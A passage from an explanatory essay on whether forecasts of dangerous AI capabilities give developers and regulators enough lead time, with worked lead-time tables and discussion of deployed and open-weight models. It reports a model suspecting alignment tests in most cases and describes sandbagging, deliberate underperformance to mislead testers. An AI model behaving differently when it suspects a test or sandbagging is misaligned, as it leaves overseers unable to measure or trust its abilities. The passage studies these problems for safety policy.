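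Such a rule matters because tests can become less informative as a model approaches a threshold, whereas a lake's warning statistics, in theory, become clearer near a fold. A model that fails an easy test clearly lacks the ability, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

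### Predicting an ability before it appears

A forecast could give warning before a dangerous model exists, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In these cases, small models do no better than guessing, so their scores don't help predict when a larger model will succeed.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used small models to predict when larger ones would succeed at a task. They fine-tuned the small models, which means they gave them extra training on the task itself. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a smaller scale than ordinary ones, and more training examples lowered that scale further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the case with no fine-tuning to estimate the scale at which an ordinary model would begin to succeed. They tested the method on four standard benchmarks where larger models had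 already shown the ability. In some cases, they could predict success in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

The approach is a little like disturbing a lake to time its recovery, since both reveal something that passive measurement would miss. But fourfold was the best result and was not typical. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would also need examples of the dangerous task, and fine-tuning on them could produce a model that needs guarding.

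A later paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), reviewed existing data on how performance changes with scale and found that it followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly minor changes in the experimental setup could alter the trend. This suggests that a developer should test a forecasting method on each kind of ability before relying on it, though it does not refute the fine-tuning method, which was designed for abilities that show no trend at first.

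In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how often an existing model will do something harmful once people send it far more requests than any test can include. They measured how likely each test request was to produce the behaviour, then used the highest of these probabilities to estimate the worst cases among a much larger number of requests. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained.

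### When the trend changes

Developers also need to know how much calendar time a forecast covers. If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a forecast that reaches k times ahead gives

12 × ln k / ln G months

Anthropic's policy illustrates a year of progress with a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, so G is 9. A forecast that spans a fourfold increase in training compute then reaches about seven and a half months ahead, and one that spans a 1.5-fold increase reaches about two months. If progress doubled in speed, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, G would be 81 and both times would halve. The formula assumes that forecasts reach as far in effective compute as they do in training compute, which nobody has established.

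AI capabilities can advance well ahead of their past trend. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. A company that had timed its security work to the old trend would have finished about seven months late. But Epoch could not establish a similar practical gain in finding flaws, so whether a forecaster saw a break from the trend might have depended on which of these two closely related abilities they measured.

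In November, METR analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. An improvement that took a year at the earlier rate would take about seven and a half weeks at the new one.

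Lower loss does not translate directly into a dangerous ability, and one company's code is a narrow measure. The result still complicates forecasts made by extending a line, like those in Ashwin and colleagues' simulations.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI model's behaviour may depend on whether the model infers that it is being tested, whereas chlorophyll in a lake does not depend on whether a sensor is recording it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

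An invented example shows how much evidence could be lost when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs 500 test scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. If all 500 represent real use, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.6 percent. But if the model suspects a test in 96 percent of them, and its behaviour in those is no guide to real use, only 20 informative scenarios remain. At the same confidence level, the developer can then rule out only rates above about 14 percent. Running more scenarios of the same kind would help slowly, since only one in 25 would be informative.

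This is close to a worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, and a model that has the same suspicion during real work may behave equally well there. The problem is also more direct for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. To mislead testers about its hacking skills, a model would have to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, the company responds to sandbagging by finding a better way to draw out the model's ability, or else by assuming a cautious upper limit for its score. A higher limit provides a larger buffer but causes more false alarms.

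### A 100-day training run

The comparison between warning and response can now be worked through for AI. The figures are an illustration with invented inputs and do not estimate any real system. Suppose a training run uses compute at a constant rate and will reach a dangerous ability on day 100. A forecast that reaches k times ahead can first detect this on day 100/k, so the lead time is

L = 100 × (1 − 1/k) days

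If the event being forecast occurs on day 100, a forecast that can look ahead to four times the elapsed time gives its warning on day 25, leaving 75 days to respond, while one that can look ahead to only 1.5 times the elapsed time gives its warning on day 67, leaving 33.

Suppose the developer needs 14 days to run and check the tests behind the forecast and 7 days to decide. Stopping the run takes negligible time, so the lag is 21 days. A regulator has to wait for the same 14 days of testing, then needs another 75 days for an ordinary order or 19 for an urgent one, as in the invented European case in the previous section. Its total lag is 89 or 33 days.

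| Forecast reaches | Lead time | Developer (21 days) | Regulator, urgent (33 days) | Regulator, ordinary (89 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times ahead | 75 days | 54 to spare | 42 to spare | 14 short |
| 2 times ahead | 50 days | 29 to spare | 17 to spare | 39 short |
| 1.5 times ahead | 33 days | 12 to spare | None to spare | 56 short |
| 1.2 times ahead | 17 days | 4 short | 16 short | 72 short |

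So a developer that is willing to stop has enough time unless the forecast gives very little warning, while a regulator that follows its ordinary procedure is too late even with the best forecast. The regulator's columns are also based on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the regulator may halt a training run, which the EU's AI Act does not expressly allow. The second is that the developer tells the regulator about a forecast, although reporting laws mostly concern incidents that have already happened.

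Lead time depends on the length of the run. In a 30-day run, the same fourfold forecast leaves 22.5 days, barely enough for the developer, and a 1.5-fold forecast leaves only 10. More computing power shortens a run of a given size but doesn't help committees meet sooner. The model may also reach the threshold before the run ends, which shortens the lead time further. If it would do so on day 40 of the 100-day run, the two forecasts leave 30 and 13 days.

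The table also assumes that the developer tests the model on exactly the right day. If tests happen only at every doubling of compute, a fourfold forecast could give its first warning as late as halfway to the threshold, leaving 50 days instead of 75. A 1.5-fold forecast could give no warning at all, because in the 100-day run the warning would have to come between day 67 and day 100, when no test takes place. Forecast errors can also shorten the warning. If the method overestimates the necessary compute by a factor of two, a fourfold reach becomes a twofold one.

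Stopping is also the easiest response. Suppose the developer wants to keep training and needs 90 days to improve its security before the model becomes dangerous. Testing and deciding take another 21 days, so it needs 111 days of warning, which no forecast can give in a 100-day run. It would have to pause for at least 36 days with the fourfold forecast and at least 78 with the 1.5-fold one. OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra, when some work had to wait for more secure systems.

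### A model already in use

A deployed model's weights stay the same unless the developer updates them, so training compute no longer drives the increase in danger. The danger grows as more people use the model and find better tools and prompts for it. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million requests, and the developer tests it on 10,000. The expected number of failures in the test is 0.01, so the developer will almost certainly see none. After release, people send 10 million requests a day, and about 10 failures occur on the first day. The first warning is the harm itself, so the lead time is zero, and the total harm depends on how many failures occur before somebody withdraws the model.

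| Time until withdrawal | Example of such a lag | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Restoring an old version after a prompt decision | 10 |
| 5 days | The GPT-4o episode | 50 |
| 6 days | California's order against Waymo | 60 |
| 75 days | The invented ordinary EU order | 750 |

The same lag can be acceptable for one danger and far too long for another, because 50 flattering answers would do little damage but 50 successful instructions for a weapon could be a catastrophe. If failures are ten times rarer, every number in the last column is a tenth as large, but the test is even less likely to reveal the problem.

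A developer can regain some lead time in two ways. The first is to forecast failures beyond the number of requests tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts reached up to 1,000 times beyond the test, which would just cover the 10 million requests of the first day in this example. The second is to release the model gradually. If 1 percent of the traffic goes to the new model, a failure occurs about once every 10 days, and the developer may detect the problem after one or two. Gradual release works only if somebody recognises a failure when it happens.

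For agents inside an AI company, monitoring can take the place of a forecast. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Setting this rule in advance shortens the decision delay. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity being monitored. The run that OpenAI ended in September 2026 took two and a half hours to stop, so the rule may be harder to follow in practice. Monitoring also gives no lead time before the first harmful action, only before those that would follow it.

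### Released weights

A developer cannot fully recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the deadline for intervention is the day of release, regardless of when the danger arrives. If a developer finishes training 30 days before a planned release, the 21-day lag leaves 9 days. The urgent regulator would be 3 days late and the ordinary one 59 days late, unless the developer postponed the release. A rule that forbade release until the tests were complete would remove the problem, since the regulator would no longer have to act before a planned release date.

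But the model may become dangerous only later, as outsiders fine-tune it and build better tools. OpenAI's framework accounts for part of this problem by suggesting that testers fine-tune a model if the company intends to release its weights. A test on the day of release still can't include tools invented later.

The safety buffer therefore has to cover every improvement people make after release. If these improvements doubled effective compute each year, a model released with a fourfold buffer would reach the threshold after two years, and one with a sixfold buffer after about two years and seven months. If they quadrupled it each year, those times would halve. The developer could not use this time to withdraw the model, but other people could use it to prepare defences, such as repairing vulnerable software.

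### Acting early on thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities can advance quickly, so policymakers often have to act before much scientific evidence is available. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make some measures impossible.

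How hard this choice is in the 100-day example depends on the lag. A developer that needs 21 days can wait until day 79, which gives it time to check an early forecast against later results. An urgent regulator has to start by day 67, and an ordinary one by day 11, two weeks before even the fourfold forecast gives its warning. The ordinary regulator cannot wait for evidence about this model, so it would have to act on general evidence about models of this kind or shorten its procedure.

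The report describes early warning systems and risk management frameworks as ways to ease the dilemma. Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first kind needs a warning lead time longer than the intervention lag, while the second avoids this requirement because release waits for evidence of safety. However, the second kind also holds back harmless models that are hard to prove safe, and there may be more of these if tests keep getting less decisive.

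A warning also has to lead to action. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The 2026 policy makes that commitment depend on competitors, because Anthropic argues that a pause by careful developers could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. The company now commits to delay while it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. A forecast on day 25 would give Anthropic 54 days to spare, but the policy would not oblige it to stop in that time if it had a close and less careful rival.
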